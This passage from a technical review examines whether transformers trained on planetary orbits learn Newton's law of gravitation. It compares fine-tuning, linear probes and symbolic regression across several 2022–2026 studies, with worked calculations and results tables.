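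The two labelled points from each test system partly address this problem. As Vafa and colleagues point out, only the distance changes within a sequence, so a single known force $F_1$ at distance $r_1$ gives every other force as $F_1r_1^2/r^2$. But to use this, the network has to memorise a separate constant for each of 1,000 systems during fine-tuning, recognise the system again and apply the constant at other distances. A network could fail to memorise the constants even if it had learned how force depends on distance.

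Even so, the missing mass does not explain everything. The perfect Newtonian network with a guessed planet mass would still produce predictions proportional to $m_2/r^2$, since the star's mass follows from the size and timing of the orbit. PySR should then have found that formula, but none of its five formulas resembles it. Fine-tuning on acceleration instead of force would have removed the missing-mass problem.

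Vafa and colleagues also ran a control that comes closer to a fair test. They trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ solar masses, and measured positions from the common centre of mass. In this setting, both masses are readable in principle. The ratio of the bodies' distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and their acceleration towards each other gives the sum. They also made the probe easier, with two labelled points from each trajectory and extrapolation only to the rest of the same trajectory. The network still did poorly, and PySR's formula for its force predictions was

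$$F \propto \frac{m_1}{e^r}$$

The force in this formula at least weakens with distance, but it falls by a factor of about 8,100 between 1 and 10 AU, compared with 100 under Newton's law. The formula also leaves out one of the masses, so swapping the two bodies would change the force between them.

The control strengthens the case against the transformer, though some of its sequences contain little information about mass because such light bodies move slowly. At a separation of 21 AU and average masses, one orbit takes about 960 years. If the intervals and sequence length stayed the same, a sequence sampled weekly covers less than ten years. In that time, gravity changes the separation by only about 0.04 AU, or three bins, relative to straight-line motion. The sequences sampled every six months cover about 250 years and are much more informative.

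### Language models

An appendix describes a smaller test of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models that were current in mid-2025. These models had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about gravity. The researchers could not fine-tune them, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, placed the star at the origin and gave the size of the force at ten of the positions. The models had to predict the force at the rest. Most of their predictions were poor, and PySR did not recover Newton's law from any of them.

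The planet's mass is no obstacle here, because one known value is enough to work out the rest. In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, the force is $2.908 \times 10^{-5}$ at the position $(-26.06, -7.01)$. The squared distance there is 728.3, and at the last position, $(-20.28, -15.66)$, it is 656.5. The last force should therefore be

$$2.908 \times 10^{-5} \times \frac{728.3}{656.5} \approx 3.23 \times 10^{-5}$$

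But the prompt labels the values "outcomes" and doesn't mention force. Even a model that can use Newton's law could fail, either by not recognizing that the law applies or by making errors in the hundreds of numbers it has to write out. The experiment also covered only five systems, and its models have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence of what language models in general can do.

### The objection to fine-tuning

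The most direct published criticism is that fine-tuning destroys what it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They left its weights unchanged and trained a linear probe, a linear regression that reads a chosen quantity from the network's internal activations. They compared its force predictions with those of a fully fine-tuned network on 50 test sets outside the training distribution:

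| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers. Among the units whose weights changed most, those that had tracked the planet's speed and distance did so less closely afterwards. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had one solar mass. They argue that training on a single stellar mass does nothing to preserve information that matters only for other masses.

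The damage is plausible and would explain why the fine-tuned network predicted forces so poorly for the solar system. But the comparison changes both the method and the training data. The linear probe learned from 10,000 simulated trajectories, while the fine-tuning data match the solar system test, with a single star and forces scaled to about 1. Separating the two effects would require training both on the same systems. Narrow data also cannot explain the failure in Vafa and colleagues' larger force test, where the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

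The linear probe's success is also open to question. On a circular orbit, the force always points opposite to the planet's position vector, so the output of a probe that reads only position would correlate perfectly with the force on that orbit. The weak result for raw positions shows that the network does more than pass its input along, but not that it calculates a force. In the Hodgkin-Huxley experiments, a regression could likewise decode a gate almost perfectly from a network that had the wrong dynamics for that gate.

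Internò and colleagues also report recovering the inverse-square law by running PySR on the linear probe's output. Their best formula is $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine expression, which they treat as noise. At 30 AU, the first term is about 0.0001, so even a small value of the sine expression would outweigh it. Another formula from the same search, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, makes the force grow with distance. The probe's result is much better than the fine-tuned network's, but it is not Newton's law.

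Their experiments with fluids show that fine-tuning can also overstate what a network learned from its original training. On a simulated supernova, the original network predicted the next state badly, and a linear probe could not read the gas's internal energy from it. After full fine-tuning on that energy, the average error fell from about 140 to 18 percent. The network had learned the quantity from the new data, so the lower error was not evidence that the original training had taught it.

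Vafa and colleagues had already given a reason to distrust probes on unchanged networks. Many different descriptions of a state may be readable from the same activations, and a probe cannot show which one the network uses. Researchers could test this by changing the activations along the direction that the probe reads as force and checking whether the next predicted positions shift as they would under a stronger or weaker pull. If the predicted orbit stayed the same, the force read by the probe would play no part in the prediction.

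Neither fine-tuning nor linear probes test the original model under conditions missing from its training data, which is the kind of test that exposes a wrong equation. Testing the transformer on orbits around a star of ten solar masses would show whether it extends the relation between mass and motion beyond its training range, but a model using Kepler's third law with the star's mass included would also pass. Adding a second heavy body would distinguish Newton's law from Kepler's. However, the training data included no planets pulling on each other, so a failure on this test would not be surprising. It would show only that ordinary orbits were not enough for the transformer to learn a force that acts between any two bodies.

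## Training transformers to compute forces, and testing them on new orbits

Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits accurately, but it predicted forces poorly after fine-tuning. In a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Liu and colleagues asked what would lead a transformer to compute forces. They gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins, added noise to its training inputs and cut its context to the last two positions.

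Their orbits were simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues. A single planet moves around a fixed sun with $GM = 1$, on an ellipse with a semi-major axis $a$ between 0.5 and 2 and an eccentricity of up to 0.8. Each run starts at the planet's closest approach to the sun and lists 100 positions, 0.2 units of time apart. One orbit takes between 2.2 and 17.8 units of time, so every run covers at least one full orbit.

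### Coordinates instead of bins

When a network receives positions as bins, neighbouring bins start training with unrelated vectors, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. The earlier transformer never fully learned this, so its map of positions was rough, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. On that map, a circular orbit becomes four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot compute an inverse-square force without reliable distances, though they acknowledge that the network might store positions in a nonlinear form.

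To find out what improves the map, they trained small transformers on sine waves in one dimension, using between 64 and 1,024 bins and up to about 100,000 data points. With $V$ bins and $D$ data points, the results closely followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Longer vectors helped only up to about eight dimensions.

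The formula does not extrapolate well. For the 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens that Vafa and colleagues used, it gives $1-R^2 \approx 10^{-7}$, but the measured value is 0.14. The gap may partly be due to differences between orbits and sine waves, and between the large transformer and the small ones. But progress also slowed markedly in the sine-wave experiments once Liu and colleagues used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million data points. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped much more than adding data, but made the predictions coarser.

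Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because the input already contains the position. Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a binned prediction always lands on one of a limited set of positions, whereas continuous predictions can drift without limit. Their remedy was to add random noise $\sigma\epsilon$ to the input positions during training while keeping the target exact:

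$$L = \sum_i \big\|\mathbf r_{i+1} - f(\mathbf r_i + \sigma\epsilon_i,\ \dots,\ \mathbf r_0 + \sigma\epsilon_0)\big\|^2$$

They tested the networks by giving them 50 true positions and having them generate the next 50. Without noise, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. A noise level of $\sigma = 0.1$ worked best, which is surprisingly high because the tightest orbit passes the sun at a distance of 0.1. Continuous coordinates with the best noise level were more accurate than bins with the best bin count at every training set size. Without noise, continuous coordinates could be less accurate than bins on the largest training sets, which may explain the earlier result.

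### Why two positions can be enough

Newton's law gives the acceleration, so a prediction also needs the planet's velocity. Two positions supply it. Let $\mathbf r$, $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf a$ be the present position, velocity and acceleration. For a short step $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf r(t \pm \Delta t) \approx \mathbf r \pm \Delta t\,\mathbf v + \tfrac12\Delta t^2\,\mathbf a$$

Adding the two versions cancels the velocity and leaves

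$$\mathbf r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\mathbf r_{\text{now}} - \mathbf r_{\text{before}} + \Delta t^2\,\mathbf a_{\text{now}}$$

With $\mathbf a = -GM\,\mathbf r/r^3$, the right-hand side depends only on the last two positions and $GM$. On a circular orbit at distance 1, a step of 0.2 gives an error of about 0.0001.

The formula fails badly where the planets in the data move fastest. The most eccentric of the small orbits has $a = 0.5$ and $e = 0.8$, so the planet comes within $a(1-e) = 0.1$ of the sun, where its speed is about 4.2. At that speed it would cover 0.85 in one step of 0.2, more than eight times its distance from the sun. The acceleration there is 100, so the last term of the formula is 4. If the planet is at $(0.1, 0)$, its true next position is about $(-0.29, 0.29)$, but the formula gives $(-3.51, 0.29)$, an error more than three times the orbit's major axis.

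Two positions still determine the next one during the fast passages, because only one orbit connects two positions in a given time without completing a full turn, if $GM$ and the direction of travel are known. A network with a two-point context can therefore learn to predict these passages, but it has to compute something more complicated than adding the present force.

Two positions are enough to predict the next one partly because every sun has the same mass. If $GM$ varied, the same two positions could belong to a planet orbiting a light sun or a heavy one. At distance 1, doubling $GM$ moves the next position by 0.04. Measuring an acceleration and inferring $GM$ from it takes at least three positions.

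Two positions would also be poor context for the binned data of Vafa and colleagues. For a planet 1 AU from a star of one solar mass, the force term over one week is about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one bin. At 30 AU, it is about a thousandth of a bin, so rounding hides the acceleration unless the network combines many positions.

### Forces and ellipses in the activations

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for two groups of quantities in the trained networks. One group contained the size of the force and its two components. The other described the ellipse by its two half-diameters and its Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector, which points towards the closest approach and, for $GM = 1$, has a length equal to the eccentricity. For each quantity, they reported the best $R^2$ from any layer:

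| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The results changed gradually from one to the other at intermediate context lengths. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers with a short context learn a Newtonian model, which computes forces, while those with a long context learn a Keplerian model, which fits an ellipse and continues the curve.

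The long-context network predicted more accurately, which they attribute to its greater robustness to noise. The two-point formula supports this explanation. If each of the last two positions has an independent error of size $s$, then $2\mathbf r_{\text{now}} - \mathbf r_{\text{before}}$ has an error of about $2.2s$. At distance 1, position errors of 0.02 are enough to make this error exceed the force term of 0.04. A network with 100 positions can average out such errors.

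The probe results are a clear sign that context length changes what the activations contain. They are weaker evidence about the method of prediction, because rearranging the two-point formula gives

$$\mathbf a_{\text{now}} \approx \frac{\mathbf r_{\text{next}} - 2\mathbf r_{\text{now}} + \mathbf r_{\text{before}}}{\Delta t^2}$$

In most transformers, the output is a linear function of the last layer's activations. If that layer also encodes the two input positions linearly, a linear probe can recover the force from those positions and the predicted next one, regardless of how the network made the prediction. The long-context network's lower force score might then mean only that it doesn't keep the previous position in a form the probe can read.

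This shortcut is inaccurate on the fast passages. At the closest approach in the example above, the rearranged formula gives an acceleration of about 19 instead of 100. If the probe's force estimates are also accurate there, the network must contain something closer to the real force law. Researchers could check this by fitting the same regression to the three positions alone and comparing its $R^2$ with the probe's, separately for slow and fast passages.

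### From reading a force to using it

The probes also do not show whether the networks use the quantities they encode. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) cites studies of vision transformers and language models in which the information a probe could read often differed from the information that affected the output. Researchers have tested whether other networks use encoded information by changing the activations.

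*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) does this by deletion. It replaces an activation $h$ with $h - Ph$, where $P$ projects onto the directions that a probe uses. As a control, it deletes the same number of random directions. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) instead pushes the activations of three video generators along a probe's direction for rolling to the right, in videos where an object would otherwise roll left. This reversed the motion far more often than asking for rightward motion in the prompt, which worked in 30 percent of cases for one generator and in 4 percent or fewer for the other two. The control was a push along the leftward direction.

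For an orbit transformer, Newton's law also predicts the size of the effect. Adding $\delta\mathbf a$ to the acceleration should move the next position by $\Delta t^2\,\delta\mathbf a$. With a step of 0.2, doubling the pull at distance 1 should put the next position 0.04 closer to the sun. The intervention has to be made in an early layer, because in the last layer the probe's direction may partly coincide with the predicted position, so the prediction would move even if the network never used a force.

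*LAWFUL* (2026) proposes a general framework for judging a model's internal computation against a known physical law. Liu and colleagues list their reliance on probes as a limitation, and they did not extract a formula from their networks.

They also did not test their main claim about extrapolation. They speculate that a force-based network would predict motion outside its training data and that a curve-fitting one would not. A star with a different $GM$ would be an unfair test of the two-point network, which has no way to detect the change. A flyby of the original star would be fairer, since the force law still holds but the path is not an ellipse. A test could also push the planet partway through a run. Soon afterwards, the two-point network receives only positions from the new orbit, while the long-context network still receives many from the old one. If the new orbit resembled those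 in training, however, success would show that a short context helps, not that the network had learned the force law.

Long contexts can also help with unfamiliar systems. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) trained small transformers on one system and tested them on another, for 100 pairs of systems. The forecasts beat simple baselines such as predicting the mean, and the paper attributes this to long contexts. A network that has to infer an unknown stellar mass would also need to use its context to adapt to an unfamiliar system.

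### Forecasts on changed orbits

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested orbit transformers under several such changes. Their networks are about the size of Vafa and colleagues' and also use 7,000 bins and a long context, but the team trained them on 100,000 systems instead of 10 million. Each system has one planet and one star, with masses between 0.0001 and 0.0101 solar masses, and the planet orbits at 0.3 to 32 AU.

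The plain network predicts absolute positions. Christou and colleagues compared it with several modified versions:

- The angular-momentum version has an extra output that learns the planet's angular momentum during training. Forecasts do not use this output.
- The relative version predicts how the planet's position changes relative to the star.
- The pairwise version builds on the relative one and adds a module that proposes the planet's next displacement from the distances and relative motions of the bodies.
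- Temporal training adds a task in which the network predicts how its internal state will change as the planet moves.

The networks received 32 time steps and forecast the next 128. The table shows the mean squared position error in AU², averaged over three training runs and 16 systems, and the drift in angular momentum, for which lower is better. For the last column, the researchers ran a separate test in which they fine-tuned the network from one training run of each version to predict forces. The column shows the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, so 1 means the directions match exactly.

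| Version | Position error | Angular-momentum drift | Force direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.076 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Plain, angular momentum | 0.144 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Relative | 0.203 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Relative, temporal | 0.140 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise | 0.063 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise, temporal | 0.144 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The three scores rank the networks differently. The pairwise network had the most accurate forecasts but the worst force directions. Some of the differences are also less certain than they look. One training run with an error of 2.97 accounts for most of the plain network's average error. Its other two runs had errors of 0.18 and 0.08.

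Many of the forecasts also cover only a small part of an orbit. A planet 16 AU from a star of 0.01 solar masses takes 640 years to complete an orbit, but the 128 time steps cover about 2.4 years in some systems and 62 years in the others.

For the tests on changed orbits, Christou and colleagues created matched sets of systems that differ mainly in one property. The table gives the mean squared position errors in AU². Most of these forecasts cover 64 time steps.

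| Test | Relative | Relative, temporal | Pairwise | Pairwise, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Eccentricity 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Eccentricity 0.75 | 1.63 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 1.34 |
| 400 time steps | 16.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 15.4 |
| Higher masses | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Lower masses | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Four planets | 104 | 104 | 50,222 | 64,140 |

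These results do not support a general rule that the network with the lowest reference error fails worst on changed systems because it has adapted most closely to the familiar ones. The relative network with temporal training had the lowest error on the matched reference systems, and also on both eccentricity tests, the longer forecasts and the lower masses. The pairwise network had the lowest error on the original test systems. It was still the best on higher masses and second-best on eccentricity and forecast length, but its errors became enormous with four planets. Only the four-planet test resembled the expected pattern, and the pairwise network with temporal training did even worse on it.

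At an eccentricity of 0.75, the relative network with temporal training still had the lowest error of the four, but its error had risen the most, 8.2-fold.

Most of these tests are also mild. In Christou and colleagues' training distribution, about 14 percent of orbits have an eccentricity above 0.45 and about 1 percent have one above 0.75, so the eccentricity tests contain orbits that are uncommon or rare in training. A second set of tests includes stars outside the training range and produces much larger errors. But that set changes several properties at once, and even its new "nominal" systems produce errors of about 100 to 124 AU², so the results do not isolate the effect of stellar mass.

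### Adding a planet that changes nothing

The four-planet systems have no forces between planets, so adding a planet leaves the orbits of the others exactly as they were. Christou and colleagues used this in a more controlled experiment with 32 systems. They added one planet and measured the error only for the original one:

| Predictor | Original system | Planet added at 90° | Planet added at 180° |
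|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.5 | 197 | 199 |
| Relative | 0.66 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Relative, temporal | 0.35 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Pairwise | 0.62 | 12,795 | 4,413 |
| Persistence | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

With the extra planet, the relative networks were no better than persistence. The pairwise network was far worse, and the design of its module suggests why. For each other body $j$, let $\mathbf r_j$ be the vector from the planet to that body and $\mathbf w_j$ the body's motion relative to the planet during the last time step. The module proposes the displacement

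$$\mathbf d = \sum_j (\alpha_j\,\mathbf r_j + \beta_j\,\mathbf w_j)$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are learned functions of the distance, the relative speed and the angle between the two vectors. When the star is the only other body, the two-point form of Newton's law is a special case, with $\alpha = GM\Delta t^2/r^3$ and $\beta = -1$. But the module doesn't receive any masses, so, unlike Newton's law, it has no way to give a light planet less weight than a star.

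The missing masses probably don't fully explain the failures. Christou and colleagues tried normalising the contributions from the different bodies, but this did not solve the problem. None of the networks had trained on more than one planet, and just changing the order of the bodies also ruined the forecasts. The networks may therefore have failed mainly because the input format was unfamiliar, rather than because they had not learned gravity.

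A follow-up supports this reading. The researchers ran the unchanged networks on each star-planet pair separately and then combined the forecasts. On new systems with one added planet, the pairwise network had an error of 0.56, compared with 6.1 for persistence. Adding a planet can't make this method fail, because the researchers built in the assumption that planets do not affect one another, which also means the method would miss the pull between Jupiter and Saturn.

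### Which way the force points

For the force test, Christou and colleagues used orbits named after the eight planets, each with a weekly and a six-monthly series. They fine-tuned each network on 25 labelled positions per orbit and tested it on 424 others. Each star had one solar mass, about 100 times the largest mass in the original training.

The best average cosine, 0.54, would correspond to a constant error of about 57 degrees. When the researchers changed the eccentricity to 0.45 without further fine-tuning, that network's score fell to 0.51. With a star twice as heavy, it was 0.41.

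A constant arrow can also score fairly well. In the weekly series, which lasts about 9.4 years, the real Neptune would move only 21 degrees, so an arrow that never turned could have an average cosine above 0.99. Christou and colleagues found a related problem in networks that had learned forces during their original training. On one orbit, replacing all the predictions with their average raised the score from 0.37 to 0.39.

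Doubling the star's mass doesn't test the law's dependence on mass either, because it changes the strength of the force at a given position but not its direction. Christou and colleagues acknowledge this and leave testing the strength to future work.

They also trained linear probes for acceleration on four of the unchanged networks. The errors were between 0.987 and 0.994 on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, so the probes found almost nothing. A network can therefore make fairly good forecasts without containing the acceleration in a form that a linear probe can read. By contrast, Liu and colleagues obtained an $R^2$ of 0.999 from continuous coordinates, a single stellar mass and two positions.

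In *MultiEcho*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) found a similar mismatch in video models. They changed one physical property at a time in simulated scenes and compared the change in each model's output with the true change. When they varied how fast heat spreads, one model's output changed predictably, but its errors were about as large as the true effects.

### A network built around forces

A different type of network did yield Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used NASA data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained a graph network, which represents the bodies as points and every pair of bodies as a connection. It predicts accelerations as follows:

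1. For each pair, a small neural network computes an interaction vector from the displacement between the bodies and one adjustable number for each body.
2. The second body receives the same vector with the opposite sign, as Newton's third law requires.
3. The network adds up all the vectors that act on a body.
4. It divides the sum by that body's adjustable number, as in Newton's second law, $\mathbf a = \mathbf F/m$.

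The interaction vector acts as a force, and the adjustable number acts as a mass. The network computes every predicted acceleration from this vector, so no probe is needed to find the force or to show that the network uses it.

Training minimised relative errors, and the network worked with the logarithm of distance, so weak forces counted as much as strong ones. Random rotations of the data discouraged any preference for a direction. Lemos and colleagues then applied PySR to 500 examples of the learned interaction. Among more than 100 million candidates, the formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

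$$\mathbf F = -\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf r$$

The masses the network inferred were off by 9.1 percent on average. When the researchers replaced the small neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as small moons, because a body's own mass cancels from its acceleration.

The formula also predicted better than the network it came from. The network's accelerations were accurate to about 0.2 percent for a single 30-minute step, but its rollouts visibly diverged from the true orbits after several months. With the refitted masses, the formula was as accurate over three years as Newton's law with the correct masses.

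Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method depended on these built-in assumptions. The force's dependence on distance and on the two masses still had to be learned, and the data were well suited to that. The Sun and Neptune are about 12,000 times as far apart as the Earth and the Moon. The planets and moons also orbit bodies of very different masses, so the effect of mass is visible, as it wouldn't be if every orbit had the same $GM$.

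The test by Lemos and colleagues was less demanding than the result might suggest, because it covered the same bodies on the same orbits, in the three years after the 30 years of training data. They also used those three years to decide when to stop training and which runs to restart, so the test data were not fully held out. Lemos and colleagues write that the formula should work at any scale, including the motions of galaxies, while the network works only on data like its training data. They did not test either claim, although a new planetary system or a spacecraft flyby would have been enough to compare the formula with the network.
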